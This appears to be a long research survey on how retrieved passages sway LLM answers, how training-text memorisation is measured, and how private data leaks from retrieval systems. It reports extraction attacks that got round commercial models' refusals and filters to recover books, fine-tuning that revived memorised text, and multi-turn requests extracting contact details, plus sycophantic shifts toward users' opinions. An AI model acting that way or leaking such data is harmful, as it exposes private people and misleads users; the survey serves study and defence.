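Loaded wording can have a similar effect without any argument. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) built POLI-SHIFT, a dataset on ten contested topics in the US, the UK and Australia. In one experiment, they wrote pairs of questions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Across ten models, the paired answers differed by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale, in the direction of the wording. Changing the terms reversed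 the side the model took in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2% for the three closed ones.

Reversals were more common in multiple-choice answers than in free text (24.0% against 9.8% for the open-weight models). The closed models differed widely, which their average does not show. GPT-6 Luna reversed its position in 20.9% of the multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each did so in at most 0.9%.

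Building a political assumption into the question had a larger effect, averaging 1.14 points, but the effect is harder to interpret. Suppose a model mildly agrees both that immigration strains public services and that it helps the economy grow. Those views are compatible, but the scoring would rate one as a 2 and the other as a 4, and record a two-point shift. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge that their multiple-choice figure measures agreement with different statements, not purely a change of position.

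A stated opinion can also affect which facts a model selects. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 450 short news items, each with evidence for both sides. When they added a user's one-sided opinion and left the news item unchanged, the share of answers that omitted one side's facts or arguments rose from 9% to 28%, according to a panel of judge models. Most models moved towards the user's opinion, but Kimi K2.5 moved away from it. Models may treat a retrieved essay differently from a user's own opinion, so the study doesn't directly measure how the archive would affect answers.

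### Order and repetition

The order of retrieved passages can change an answer even when their content stays the same. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) tested six models on 920 biomedical questions, each paired with one correct and one incorrect document. Reversing the order of the documents changed 18.6% of answers on average, and five of the six models were clearly more accurate when the correct document came first.

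The effect isn't universal. In *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), the first documents had the most influence when they were in ranked order and the prompt mentioned the ranking. After shuffling, influence was spread evenly across positions, and the short prompts may have contributed to this.

Repeating the same argument can also change a model's answer. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) collected web passages on both sides of 1,635 yes-or-no questions and gave four models only passages that opposed their initial answers. Distinct passages reversed the answer in 63% to 68% of cases, and paraphrases of a single passage did so in 70% to 77%. Successful reversals took about two paraphrased copies on average, compared with about 1.4 distinct passages. A paraphrase is therefore no stronger than a new argument, but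 it has an effect without adding information.

Asking the model which passage influenced its answer is not a reliable check. Naphade removed each passage in turn to find the one that most affected the answer, and Llama 3.1 70B identified that passage for only 26% of 200 questions.

### When a changed answer is a fault

One view is that a model's position on a contested question shouldn't depend on which passages the retriever finds. If two people ask whether to move a confused parent into a care home and get opposite advice because the system retrieved different essays, at least one of them has a reason to complain, since neither chose the essays and no essay can settle the question for everyone. On this view, the model should describe the disagreement and keep any conclusion of its own the same whichever essays are retrieved.

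The opposing view is that retrieval is supposed to change answers. An essay about a father who twice left the gas on may raise a danger the model had overlooked, and ignoring it would be a mistake. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) shows that a model that resists suggestions can also miss useful corrections. Half the suggestions were correct answers to factual questions the model had got wrong. Claude Opus 5 looked more robust than Claude Sonnet 5 when a user suggested the answer, adopting it 21% of the time compared with Sonnet's 78%, but it also adopted only 27% of suggestions from a credible source, compared with Sonnet's 98%.

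Shapira and colleagues argue that a change of answer is justified if the support available at the time was good enough, whether or not the new answer is right. *BASIL* (2025) makes a similar idea measurable by comparing changes in a model's stated probabilities with those that Bayes' rule would require. The comparison works best where people can agree on how strong the evidence is, which they often can't for a moral argument.

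An answer shouldn't change when the passages are reversed or one of them is paraphrased, because neither adds evidence. A new, relevant fact is a good reason to change. Much of what happens with long texts seems to fall between these cases. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had six models read political texts of up to 80,000 words, after which the models changed 6.7% to 27.2% of their positions on political questions. In a smaller test of two models, hiding up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each topic didn't consistently reduce the shift. This suggests the models were responding partly to the general outlook of the text, although the search for related sentences may have missed some of the evidence.

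A model can also respond reasonably to passages that the system should never have selected. If it receives five essays in favour of care homes, it may have no way to detect that the store holds just as many against them. The fault is in the retrieval, so training the model to resist the essays would be the wrong fix.

### A test with five conditions

The developer could find out which of these effects occur in the archive by writing 200 new dilemmas and asking the model about each one under five conditions. A judge would score the advice from −1 (for example, keep the parent at home) to +1 (move the parent). The scores below are invented.

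| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| No passages | +0.10 |
| Six irrelevant passages of equal length | +0.08 |
| Balanced passages, three for each side | +0.02 |
| The same balanced passages in reverse order | +0.12 |
| One-sided passages, all six for moving | +0.45 |
| One-sided passages, all six against moving | −0.30 |

The one-sided condition has two versions because a model may be easier to move in one direction than the other. Each comparison isolates a different effect:

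| Comparison | Difference | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant passages and no passages | −0.02 | Adding any text of that length |
| Balanced and irrelevant passages | −0.06 | Relevant content when neither side has more passages |
| Reversed and original order | +0.10 | Position, since the content is identical |
| One-sided and balanced passages | +0.43 and −0.32 | The mix of views |

The balanced score depends on the order of the passages, which explains most of the model's apparent tendency, in the last row, to move more easily towards care homes. Using the average of the two orders, +0.07, changes the differences to +0.38 and −0.37. Comparing one-sided passages directly with no passages would show the total change a user might see, but would mix the effects of length, relevance and slant.

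The comparisons work only if the sets of passages are otherwise alike. The essays for and against moving should have similar lengths, tones and authors, and the irrelevant ones should come from the same archive but concern unrelated dilemmas. The developer should also run the no-passages condition twice, because sampled answers vary even when nothing has changed. Running that condition before and after any fine-tuning would separate lasting changes in the weights from the effects of the passages.

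The judge should distinguish reporting a view from endorsing it. "All six writers favoured moving their parent" accurately describes one-sided passages, while "you should move your parent" endorses their view. An average score can also miss a biased selection of reasons, so the developer should list the reasons in each set of essays and record which ones appear in the answer, much as PoliFrameQA does with facts. If the balanced essays give four reasons for moving and four against, and a typical answer repeats three for and one against, that answer is slanted even if it ends by telling the user that the choice is theirs.

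## Measuring what the model has memorised

A model may be able to recite parts of the essays it was trained on. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorisation, which is a fact about the model's weights, from extraction, which is a fact about its output. The paper also distinguishes both from market substitution, in which people use a sufficiently complete copy instead of paying for the original.

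A model may have memorised many passages that nobody has managed to extract. Text that has been extracted doesn't necessarily substitute for the original. Extracting a whole novel in order could cost its author sales, but extracting a few hundred scattered phrases probably wouldn't. Substitution hardly matters for the invented archive, because one sentence about the neighbour's debts can do harm even if the rest of the essay is never extracted.

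### What makes a model memorise

Researchers can extract a larger share of a model's training text when the text is repeated more often, the model is larger or the prompt is longer. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues measured all three effects in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2023). A six-billion-parameter model correctly continued 33% of the sampled training passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token one. A longer prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the 50-token test understated how much the model had memorised. The sample deliberately included heavily repeated text, and the estimate for the whole training set was about 1%. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, cite estimates from 0.1% to 10%, depending on the model and technique.

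Repeating a sequence in the training data disproportionately increases how often a model generates it. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022), Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found that when a sequence appeared ten times in the training data, models generated it about 1,000 times as often as a sequence that appeared once.

Developers usually train on a small curated collection several times, which raises the risk that the model memorises it. Four passes over the archive show the model every essay four times in a short run, with little other text in between. With the education weights of 0.5 and 2.17, an average of four passes becomes two for each graduate essay and almost nine for each of the others. The writers of those other essays therefore bear more of the privacy risk. Repeated passes over one file differ from copies scattered through a web crawl,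 so the thousandfold figure may not apply here, but repetition probably still increases memorisation.

### Ruling out coincidence and copying

In the usual test, researchers give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training text and check whether it produces the next 50. The strict version, which *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLM* (2025) defines formally, requires an exact match when the model picks the most probable token at every step.

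Fifty tokens is about 37 English words. Length matters because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(passage) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

A fluent model could easily write "put the kettle on and sat down" without having memorised it. But to produce 37 words of an essay by luck, it would have to make the same choice as the writer about 50 times in a row.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often short matches occur without memorisation. They gave OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages it had trained on and 5,000 from entries dated after its cutoff. The later passages are negative controls, text the model can't have memorised. With 10-token endings, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the controls. An experiment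 without controls would have counted all 7.54% as memorisation. With 50-token endings, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the one control match turned out to be text that had been in the training data.

Controls also help identify prompts that give the answer away. A chatbot asked to repeat a sentence will do so whether or not the sentence was in its training data. A less obvious case is a published method that searches for a short prompt that makes a model output a chosen sentence. Its developers succeeded with Wayne Gretzky's line about missing every shot you don't take. Cooper and colleagues repeated this with Llama 2 13B, then succeeded just as well with a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model's training ended. The method therefore can't establish that Llama 2 memorised Gretzky's line, though the model may well have done so.

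To turn the comparison into a test, the researchers score a passage by the probability the model gives it and compare that score with those of N controls:

p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

With 5,000 controls and a permitted false-positive rate of 0.1%, a passage passes the test only if at most four controls score as high or higher. The test limits only false positives, so a passage that fails it may still be in the weights. It also depends on the controls resembling the passages under test. The developer of an archive can hold a random 500 essays out of training to serve as nearly ideal controls, which could support a false-positive rate as low as 1 in 501.

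### Once in a thousand tries

Most chatbots choose tokens partly at random, so a passage may come out on some tries and not on others. If its probability on each try is p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a passage on each try, the chance that it produces the passage at least once in 1,000 tries is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. Reaching 95% takes about 3,000 tries.

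A 50-token passage that the model reproduces once in 1,000 tries is unlikely to be a lucky hit. A probability of 0.001 for the whole passage means that the model gives each correct token a probability of about 87% on average (a geometric mean). To measure how predictable unmemorised prose is, Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on books that came out after its training, each by the same author as a book in the training data. The most predictable 50-token passages in the new books had probabilities of between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹ (roughly 29% to 38% per token), at least a billion billion times lower than 0.001.

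The researchers first had to remove text from the control books that the model had already been trained on. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which was certainly in the training data.

Using the highest score in each new book as the threshold, Cooper and colleagues found evidence of memorisation for 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and almost none of *Killer Instinct*. A single matched book isn't enough to establish an error rate, so passages just above the threshold are weaker evidence than those far above it. In practice, though, the model would never output most of this text. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ needs about 3 × 10²¹ tries for a 95% chance of appearing. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* had a 95% chance of appearing word for word within 100,000 tries, or 18.7% if small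 differences were allowed. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling text "extractably memorized" only if it passes the comparison with controls and comes out within a realistic number of tries.

### Planted codes

The 50-token standard suits novels, but the private details in the archive are shorter. A model might produce a four-word sentence like "My father has Parkinson's" in any story about care homes without having memorised it. A developer can measure the risk to short details by planting canaries (invented strings that occur nowhere else) in the training data.

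Carlini, Liu and colleagues introduced the method in *The Secret Sharer* (2019). Suppose the developer adds the sentence "The reference on my mother's file was 418362" to one essay, with the digits chosen at random. After training, the developer computes the probability of that sentence with each of the million possible six-digit numbers and ranks them. The exposure score is

exposure = log₂(number of possible codes) − log₂(rank of the planted code)

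If the planted code ranks first, the exposure is at its maximum of log₂ 1,000,000, or about 19.9. At rank 1,000 it is about 10, and at rank 500,000 it is 1. The unplanted codes act as controls because a model that had learned nothing would be equally likely to give the planted code any rank. The chance of an exposure of 10 or more would be 2⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000.

The score can reveal a partial leak that ordinary prompting would miss. A model that ranks the code 1,000th out of a million would rarely output it, but anyone who could try the top thousand candidates would find it. The developer could plant 200 codes, each in 1, 4 or 16 essays, and see how many repetitions make exposure climb. Random numbers are unusual in essays, so the model may memorise them more or less readily than a diagnosis. Some canaries should therefore be invented diagnoses and debts, which the developer can rank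 against equally plausible alternatives. The test also has to use the planned number of training passes, because memorisation after one pass is a poor guide to memorisation after nine.

### Books in commercial models

The companies behind commercial chatbots train them to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and many also filter the output. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested whether books could still come out of four such systems in August and September 2025. They counted only long, nearly word-for-word stretches. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

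| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did the team have to get round safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

Readers can't use the table to rank the companies by risk, as the researchers warn. Each figure comes from a single run, and the settings differed between models because the researchers used those that recovered the most text from each. They also chose mainly books that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorised. Even so, most of their experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the exception, producing almost all of two copyrighted books and two in the public domain.

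The team told the companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. By then Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chatbot, but the method still worked on some of the other systems. All four models are now old. The result is still good evidence that refusal training and filters can leave memorised text in place, but it is little help in estimating how much of a typical book any current model would reproduce.

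Fame probably explains much of the difference between books. Lemley and Cooper describe an experiment in which Llama 3.1 70B, given a snippet of the opening, reproduced all 304 pages of the same Harry Potter novel almost exactly. The same procedure recovered nothing from Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data. Harry Potter is quoted widely on the web, whereas an obscure essay is repeated in the training data only if the developer repeats it.

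### The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) claim in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that customers can fine-tune a model to reproduce books it memorised in pretraining, even if it refused to recite anything when the developer tested it before release. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose, then gave them summaries of passages from books that were not in the fine-tuning set. Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced text by more than 30 other authors.

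The headline figure is that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books. This is the share of a book's words that fall in any match of five or more consecutive words, pooled over 100 answers to each summary. Cooper considers the measure invalid for three reasons. First, five words is far below the usual 37, and a phrase like "two cups on the table" need not come from the book. Second, the summaries supply names, events and sometimes exact phrases in their original order. Liu and colleagues discount any run of five words that also appears in the summary, but a model can still rebuild a longer run from words scattered through it. Third, in the version Cooper reviewed, nobody had run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training, which would have shown how much "coverage" arises without memorisation.

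Some of the paper's results supported these objections. For 24 of the 243 book-model pairs, coverage was between 20% and 51% even though no answer matched more than 20 consecutive words of its passage. After fine-tuning on machine-written stories, GPT-4o still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*, a result the researchers had described as near-zero extraction.

Liu and colleagues don't appear to have published a separate reply, but a later version of their paper answers part of the criticism. It includes a breakdown of the covered words by the length of the longest match that contains them:

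| Length of match | Fine-tuned on another author | Fine-tuned on the same author |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 76.6% | 89.8% |
| 10–19 words | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| 20–49 words | 6.1% | 1.8% |
| 50 words or more | 5.6% | 1.7% |

Average coverage was 48.5% of a book in the first setting and 35.2% in the second. Matches of 50 words or more therefore covered about 3% of an average book in the first setting and 0.6% in the second. Short matches make up most of the headline measure, so on this evidence Cooper is right about it.

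The later version also estimates how much coverage arises by chance. Two unrelated books overlap by 0.9% on average, and a book overlaps by 11.1% with the models' answers about other books, which is almost a third of the average coverage in the same-author setting. The 11.1% is probably too low, because those answers came from summaries of a different book and so couldn't take the right names and events from them. Liu and colleagues tested borrowing separately and found that summaries with more of the original wording didn't lead to longer matches (all correlations were within ±0.09). This is useful evidence about the longest matches, but it doesn't measure how many five-word matches a summary can produce. New books, with summaries of their own passages, would still be the better control.

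These objections do not explain the long matches. GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words, and the longest run from any model exceeded 460 words. No summary half as long as the passage could supply matches that long. Cooper accepts that these results are real extraction and that fine-tuning can make a model output memorised text, which earlier work had shown with *New York Times* articles. The later version adds further support. Llama 3.1 405B had coverage of up to 92% before instruction tuning, which cut it to between 10.5% and 24.5%. Fine-tuning on Murakami raised it again to between 49.7% and 80.3%.

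The matches are a poor substitute for the book. They come out in fragments, mixed with invented text, and somebody needs the book itself to write the summaries and put the pieces in order. Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o answers cost about $11,500 for 81 books, or around $140 each, far more than a paperback. Cooper co-wrote the rival book studies and the paper on controls, and so has a stake in the standards under discussion, but the arithmetic is easy to check.

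A developer who uses the archive should test the model again after any later fine-tuning, and shouldn't take a refusal as evidence that the model has memorised none of it.

### Whether the weights are a copy

If the law treats a model's weights as containing a copy of a book, copying the model also copies the book, even if nobody ever prompts the model for it. Courts disagree on whether weights contain such copies. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's model contained copies of song lyrics, a decision now under appeal, while an English court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself a copy of Getty's photographs. According to Lemley and Cooper, US courts haven't yet decided the question.

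*The Files are in the Computer* (2024) explains why a model should not count as a copy of a work merely because it has some chance of producing it. A model gives at least a tiny probability to any text of a given length, so that rule would make it a copy of every book, including those nobody has written yet.

US law requires a copy to be fixed in a form stable enough for someone to perceive or reproduce the work from it. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to apply this requirement functionally and find a copy only where the work is straightforward to extract. Llama 3.1 70B would then contain the first Harry Potter novel, because a short prompt reliably produces it, but not *Sandman Slim*. A work that comes out once in 1,000 tries is harder to classify. The other 999 outputs aren't stored in the model as finished text, and Lemley and Cooper doubt that the remaining one is either. They compare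 what the model stores to ingredients rather than a meal, and conclude that the model has memorised the work but probably doesn't contain a copy in the legal sense.

This line is problematic because it depends on the method of extraction. A continuation with a probability of 1 in 1,000 may still be far more probable than any other, and a search for the most probable continuation would then find it at the first attempt. The same weights could therefore become a copy when somebody invents a better search. Lemley and Cooper acknowledge this, and they call their conclusion tentative and its policy results unsatisfying. For instance, their conclusion would expose companies that publish their weights to more liability, since every download would make another copy. Courts might still excuse the copying as fair use or as trivial. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the cases the article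 discusses, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

Copyright law is also a poor guide to privacy. It doesn't protect facts, so a model can reveal a father's diagnosis in new wording without infringing copyright.

### Four ways to reduce memorisation

Deduplication is the easiest remedy. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2022) that one 61-word sentence appeared more than 60,000 times in a widely used web corpus. Models trained on the deduplicated data produced memorised text about a tenth as often, with no loss of quality. But removing exact copies isn't enough. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) reports that an altered copy can add up to 0.8 times as much memorisation as an exact one. Deduplication also doesn't prevent memorisation from repeated passes over a file with no duplicates.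 For a small archive, cutting nine passes to two may reduce memorisation more than deduplication does.

Removing personal details before training protects only the details the developer finds. Software can recognise most names and phone numbers, but it may miss a description of a father with Parkinson's who twice left the gas on, which would identify him to everyone in his village. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (2025), by Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, found that removing some people's details could also lead a model to memorise other people's. Adding more personal details made the extraction of existing ones up to about 7.5 times as common. A developer who removes one family's essay on request should repeat the canary test, because the risk to the remaining families may have changed.

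A third approach is to leave some tokens out of the training loss. In *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (2024), Hans, Wen and colleagues leave out about a quarter of them, so the model never learns to predict those tokens in that passage. Training must skip the same tokens every time the passage appears, or the model would learn them on later passes. To reproduce the passage, the model has to guess each skipped token. If a 50-token passage has 12 skipped tokens and each guess is right 40% of the time, the chance of getting them all right is 0.4¹², or about 1 in 60,000. After 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles, a seven-billion-parameter model trained in the ordinary way had memorised 84 of them word for word, while the model trained with skipped tokens had memorised none.

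The method works impressively well for long passages but protects short details much less. If the program skips a quarter of tokens at random, a three-token diagnosis has a 0.75³ ≈ 42% chance of containing no skipped tokens. The developer could skip the private details instead, but would first have to find them, and could then just as well delete them. Skipping tokens also reduces what the model can learn from each essay, so it may need more text to learn as much.

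Differential privacy is the only one of the four that comes with a guarantee. Let D be the archive and D′ the same archive without one essay. Training is differentially private if, for any set S of possible resulting models,

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. Epsilon (ε) limits how much one essay can change the odds of any outcome, and δ is a very small allowance for exceptions. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the daughter's essay was or wasn't in the archive. Ignoring δ, nothing the model does can raise that belief above 52.5% if ε is 0.1, or 88% if ε is 2. With ε at 8 the limit is 99.97%, which guarantees almost nothing. (Guessing from a model's behaviour whether a document was in its training data is called membership inference.)

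The training program computes the change to the weights from each essay separately, shrinks any change above a set size, and then adds random noise to the total. The noise hides what any one essay contributed while preserving the patterns that many essays share.

Differential privacy can greatly reduce a model's quality. Google pretrained VaultGemma (2025), a one-billion-parameter model, with ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, and found no detectable memorisation when it prompted the model with 50 tokens of training text. VaultGemma scored 11.2% on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3, Google's ordinary model of the same size. Google judged VaultGemma about as capable as ordinary models from five years earlier. Applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning usually reduces quality less, because the model has already learned the language.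 But with only 10,000 essays, there are fewer contributions to average out the added noise.

The guarantee also covers only the unit that the developer chooses. If the daughter and her brother both wrote about their father's illness, protecting each essay separately gives weaker protection to the fact they share, so the developer should group a family's essays and limit their combined influence. A developer who can't use a small ε may still benefit from adding a little noise. In *The Secret Sharer*, even noise too weak to give any useful guarantee reduced the exposure of a planted code to almost nothing. That result comes from one kind of canary in a small model, so the developer would have to plant codes and measure their exposure again. None of these four methods protects essays that the finished system can still retrieve.

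## Protecting private documents in a system that retrieves

A system can leak an essay that its model never trained on. Once the retriever puts the essay in the context, the model only has to copy it, which is much easier than recalling it from the weights. The developer therefore has to protect the retrieval store separately.

### Where private text can escape

Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 72 papers on privacy in retrieval systems and sorted the leaks by where they start.

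| Where the leak starts | Example from the archive |
|---|---|
| Collected documents | Too many staff can open the shared drive that holds the essays |
| Search index | Someone who obtains the embeddings reconstructs text from them |
| Retrieved passages | The retriever selects a private passage for a user who shouldn't see it |
| Answer | The model repeats a private detail from a passage |
| Prompts | A log, cache or conversation history keeps what a user typed, and someone else sees it |

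Systems often store answers in the same logs and caches, so a detail that leaks once can leak again.

A trained decoder can recover much of a text's original wording from its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Is Not One Event*, surveyed 118 studies of defences for retrieval systems. In one of those studies, encrypting the embeddings lowered a score for overlap between the recovered and original text from 83 to 12. The index usually also points to the text of each chunk, which needs no decoding. Bodea and colleagues found no work on protecting that text.

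A retrieval system can reveal private text even when no one is attacking it. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) gives the example of a medical assistant that answers an ordinary question about radiation therapy with details of an identifiable patient. Deliberate requests can also extract private text. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, sent 250 such requests to a system with a store of medical conversations and 250 to one with a store of emails. In each case, GPT-3.5 Turbo copied at least 20 tokens in a row from the store in response to about 46% of the requests. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LeakDojo*, found that the newer models GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash also leaked retrieved text, and that models that were better at following instructions tended to leak more.

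### Recalled or copied

When a private detail appears in an answer, an auditor needs to know whether the model recalled it from the weights or copied it from the context. Deleting the source document from the store can prevent copying but not recall. The basic check is to search for the detail in everything the model received before answering, including the retrieved passages, earlier turns and the user's question. If the detail is there, the auditor can't count it as recall. If it isn't, the model either recalled or guessed it.

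A developer who uses the same essays for training and retrieval could make this check easier by planting invented phone numbers in some of them. Each of those essays would have one number in the training copy and a different one in the retrieval store. If a planted number appeared in an answer, the developer could then tell which copy it came from.

### Enron contact details over ten turns

Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, used the basic check to study whether retrieval makes a model less likely to reveal its training data. They tested three models whose public training corpus includes emails from Enron, the US energy company that collapsed in 2001. The targets were 168,202 email addresses and 23,878 phone numbers from those emails. The retrieval store held 200,000 passages from Wikipedia, and a scan of the source text found none of the targets.

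Each conversation had ten turns. The first message contained the opening words of a real Enron email, and the other nine invited the model to give contact details. The researchers varied whether the system retrieved two passages at every turn, and whether the model saw the whole conversation so far or only the latest message. They ran 200 conversations under each condition and repeated them with three random seeds.

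The details that count as new disclosures at turn t are

Pₜ = Oₜ − (O₁ ∪ … ∪ Oₜ₋₁) − Iₜ

where Oₜ is the set of target details in the answer at turn t, Iₜ is the set in the model's input at that turn, and the minus signs remove items from a set. Suppose the first message contains Ann's address and the model repeats it. The model then gives Bob's address at turn 2, gives it again at turn 5, and adds a phone number at turn 7. The conversation has two disclosures, Bob's address and the phone number. The rule makes a large difference. In the main experiment, 29% to 53% of all matches, depending on the model, were already in the input.

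The table gives the average number of disclosures per conversation:

| Model | No retrieval, history cleared | No retrieval, full history | Retrieval, history cleared | Retrieval, full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1.68 | 1.77 | 0.29 | 1.09 |
| Pythia 12B | 1.87 | 1.57 | 0.33 | 1.16 |

Retrieval reduced disclosure by 74% to 83% when the system cleared the history, but by only 26% to 38% when it kept the history. With retrieval on, keeping the full history produced 3.6 to 4.9 times as many disclosures as clearing it.

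Much of the benefit of retrieval did not depend on the relevance of the retrieved text. Khaderi and colleagues replaced the retrieved passages with random ones of the same length from the same store. With the history cleared, the random passages produced 91% to 99.5% of the reduction. With full history they produced 47% to 78%, though that estimate is noisy, and the reduction was statistically significant for only one of the three models. Any unrelated text seems to make the model less likely to continue in the style of an Enron email.

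Shortening the history to only the previous turn increased disclosure by 4% to 25%, probably because the model's last reply read enough like an Enron email to prompt another. Clearing the history entirely cut disclosure by 72% to 79%, but a chatbot with no history can't answer a follow-up question such as "and what about her brother?"

Without retrieval, the effect of history was inconsistent, and Pythia 12B disclosed less with full history. This is partly because full history keeps the addresses from the first message in the input, and repeating an address that is already in the input doesn't count as disclosure.

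Some of the disclosures may be good guesses. Many Enron addresses combine a first and last name, and with retrieval and full history, 42% to 54% of the counted addresses could have been built from words in the input or the reply. With these excluded, there were still 3.6 to 4.4 times as many disclosures with full history as without. The phone numbers are harder to explain as guesses. Someone who knew the first six digits and guessed the last four would get a real Enron number 4% to 7% of the time, but 21% to 41% of the models' numbers were real. An outsider would still struggle to use the output, because only 18% to 28% of the new email addresses the models produced were real targets.

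### How this compares with a single question

The earlier result from Zeng and colleagues looked much more reassuring. They sent 5,000 single-turn requests to GPT-Neo 1.3B, another model trained on the Enron emails. It output 245 email addresses from its training data without retrieval, but only 2 when retrieving from a store of Wikipedia text.

Part of that drop came from adding text. Putting 50 random tokens before the request reduced the count to 62, about three quarters of the fall from 245 to 2. In a second test, the model had to continue emails from their first 100 tokens. Random tokens made almost no difference (211 successes against 213), but Wikipedia passages reduced the successes to 70. Retrieved text can therefore have a larger effect than random tokens, although the passages may have been longer than 50 tokens.

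The two studies counted disclosures differently, so the 99% drop in one isn't directly comparable to the 26% drop in the other. But a developer who tests only single questions could badly underestimate how much the system discloses in a long conversation.

Adding a retrieval store can also expose more private data than it protects. When Zeng and colleagues gave a model a store of other people's emails, it revealed 17 phone numbers from its training data, down from 27, but it also revealed 65 from the store. The total of 82 was about three times what the model revealed alone.

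All four models date from 2021 to 2023 and have no chat training. Khaderi and colleagues chose their models because the experiment needed a public training corpus known to contain the targets. Current chatbots may refuse such requests more often, but they are much larger, and larger models tend to memorise more. The results are better evidence that history and added text matter than of how much a current system would disclose.

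### A question about dates

Suppose the developer stores the invented archive for retrieval, and a user asks when care homes closed to visitors in 2020. The best match is a passage from an essay in which a son writes that his mother's home closed on 12 March and that he then rang the night nurse on her own mobile, and he gives the number. The user wanted only a date, but a model that copies too much of the passage will also give a stranger the nurse's number. She didn't write the essay and probably doesn't know it exists.

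Several defences might prevent this, but published results probably make them look more effective than they are. Of the 118 studies that Liu and colleagues surveyed, 108 reported that their defence improved protection. Researchers almost always tested their defence against attacks they had set up themselves, and only 11 studies let the attacker ask several questions and adapt each one to the previous answer.

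### Checking access before the search

The first defence is to stop the retriever from finding documents the user isn't allowed to see. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) lists the usual methods: labelling each passage with the users who may read it, keeping a separate index for each group, and putting a gateway in front of the database.

A retrieval system should check a user's permissions before it searches. Liu and colleagues cite a study of systems that retrieved the best matches before checking permissions, in which 86.1% of queries exposed text that the user wasn't allowed to see. In another study, moving the check into the database reduced leaks between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. This protection depends on accurate labels, and in one type of system, leaks returned when researchers corrupted 5% to 10% of them.

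Having a language model judge access is less dependable. *ARBITER* (2025) reports 85% accuracy for such a filter. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and wrongly blocked cases, was 0.89. Liu and colleagues report 0.93 to 0.94 for a simple fixed filter on the same task.

Shared conversations need a stricter rule, because everyone in them can read the answers. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) proposes retrieving only documents that every participant may see. If a colleague joins later, the developer should also check the existing conversation history.

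If only a few researchers can retrieve essays with contact details, an ordinary user's question about visitors will retrieve a different essay. The user can still get a date from it without seeing the nurse's number. But a researcher with access could receive the number without asking for it. Only 16 of the 118 surveyed studies tested what an authorised user could extract.

### Removing or replacing private details

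*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) therefore recommends filtering sensitive details out of documents that the user is allowed to read. This is the best defence for the nurse. A program can replace most phone numbers with a marker before the essays enter the index, while keeping the date and the son's reasoning.

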